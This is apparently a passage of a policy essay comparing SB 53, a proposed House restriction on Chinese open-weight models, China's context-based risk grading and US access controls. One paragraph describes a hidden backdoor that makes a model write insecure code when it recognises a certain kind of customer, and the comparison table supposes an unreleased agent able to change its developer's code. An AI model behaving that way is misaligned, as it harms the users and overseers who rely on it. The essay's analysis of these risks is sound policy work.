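SB 53 treats substitutes differently from Anthropic's argument in June. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's model that gives the same answer. This prevents each release from making the next one look harmless, but a developer may have to assess a danger that restricting its own model would hardly reduce.

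Most of what companies disclose about internal use under the law goes to the state and stays confidential. Companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security. Customers and researchers learn how a company says it manages the risk, but not which systems an internal agent can change.

### Chinese open weights in American infrastructure

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed restricting where people can use certain models. Their report recommends barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The proposal would not be binding unless Congress acted on it.

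American companies use these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt. The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs regard this as a security risk and warn that companies would need years to remove the models later. They also want the United States to develop more open models, which would make a ban less costly for affected companies.

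Because the proposal restricts where a model can be used, it would be easier to enforce than a ban on release. Nobody can recall a Chinese developer's weights from the internet, but a federal agency knows its contractors and can require them to list the models they use. A travel company could keep using a model that a power grid operator had to remove. The rule would limit the damage a faulty or sabotaged model could do without changing its abilities.

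It would work less well as a measure of how dangerous a model is. A contractor that uses a Chinese hosted service might send its data to China, but running downloaded weights on an isolated computer avoids this. The more relevant worry with downloaded weights is a hidden fault, such as writing insecure code when the model recognises a certain kind of customer. American or French weights can have faults too, and an attacker can tamper with any copy. China's Framework 3.0 also lists altered weights and hidden backdoors as risks, along with other countries cutting off supplies of chips and software. Both governments thus worry about depending on technology they do not control.

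The word "Chinese" would also need a definition. Suppose an American firm fine-tunes a Chinese model, trains a smaller model on its answers, and sells a coding tool that uses the smaller model. A federal contractor may not know where the tool came from. If the contractor later removes the tool, the code the tool wrote stays in the product. A rule based on the origin of the weights would cover the fine-tuned model, might miss the smaller one, and would do nothing about the code unless somebody inspected it.

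### How the designs compare

Grading by context, control over access and duties on developers each deal with some cases that the others leave out:

| Case | China's grading by context | US control over access | California's duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest model recommends treatment in a hospital | Covers it well | Irrelevant if the model is ordinary | Covers it only if the model and developer are large enough |
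| A powerful hosted model can help attackers | Covers it once someone builds an application | Covers it well if attackers have no substitute | Requires a policy but no official approval |
| An unreleased agent can change its developer's code | Fits poorly, because no public application exists | Leaves it out | Covers it if the possible harm is catastrophic |
| A criminal alters downloaded weights at home | Names the danger, but the criminal will not grade himself | Comes too late | Covers the original developer's work before release |

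Grading by context works best for distinguishing an assistant that handles refunds from one that helps to treat patients. In a hospital, the people who judge the risk know the hospital but may know little about the model, and their grade has no effect on somebody who intends harm. China's framework also lets companies describe their use in the most harmless terms. An independent check would matter most for applications graded just below a level that brings extra duties.

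Access controls directly target malicious users and can take effect within hours. They are weakest against accidents, because an approved customer can still connect a model to a pump it shouldn't control. They also concentrate decisions in a government that may not explain them, so a firm that loses access needs some way to appeal.

Of these designs, only duties on developers can deal with a danger before any outsider has the model. They depend heavily on the developer's honesty and on how large a company must be for the law to cover it. A small firm that runs someone else's model in a dangerous setting has none of SB 53's main duties, although its deployment may be riskier than anything the developer does.

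The three designs could support one another if information passed between them. Before a hospital grades its system, the developer needs to tell it which kinds of patients the tests left out and whether an update could change the results. The developer also needs to know when hospitals start relying on a model that it tested as a writing aid. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* notes that NIST's voluntary framework already encourages American organisations to define AI risks in their particular contexts. A hospital cannot do that properly with only marketing material and access to the model.
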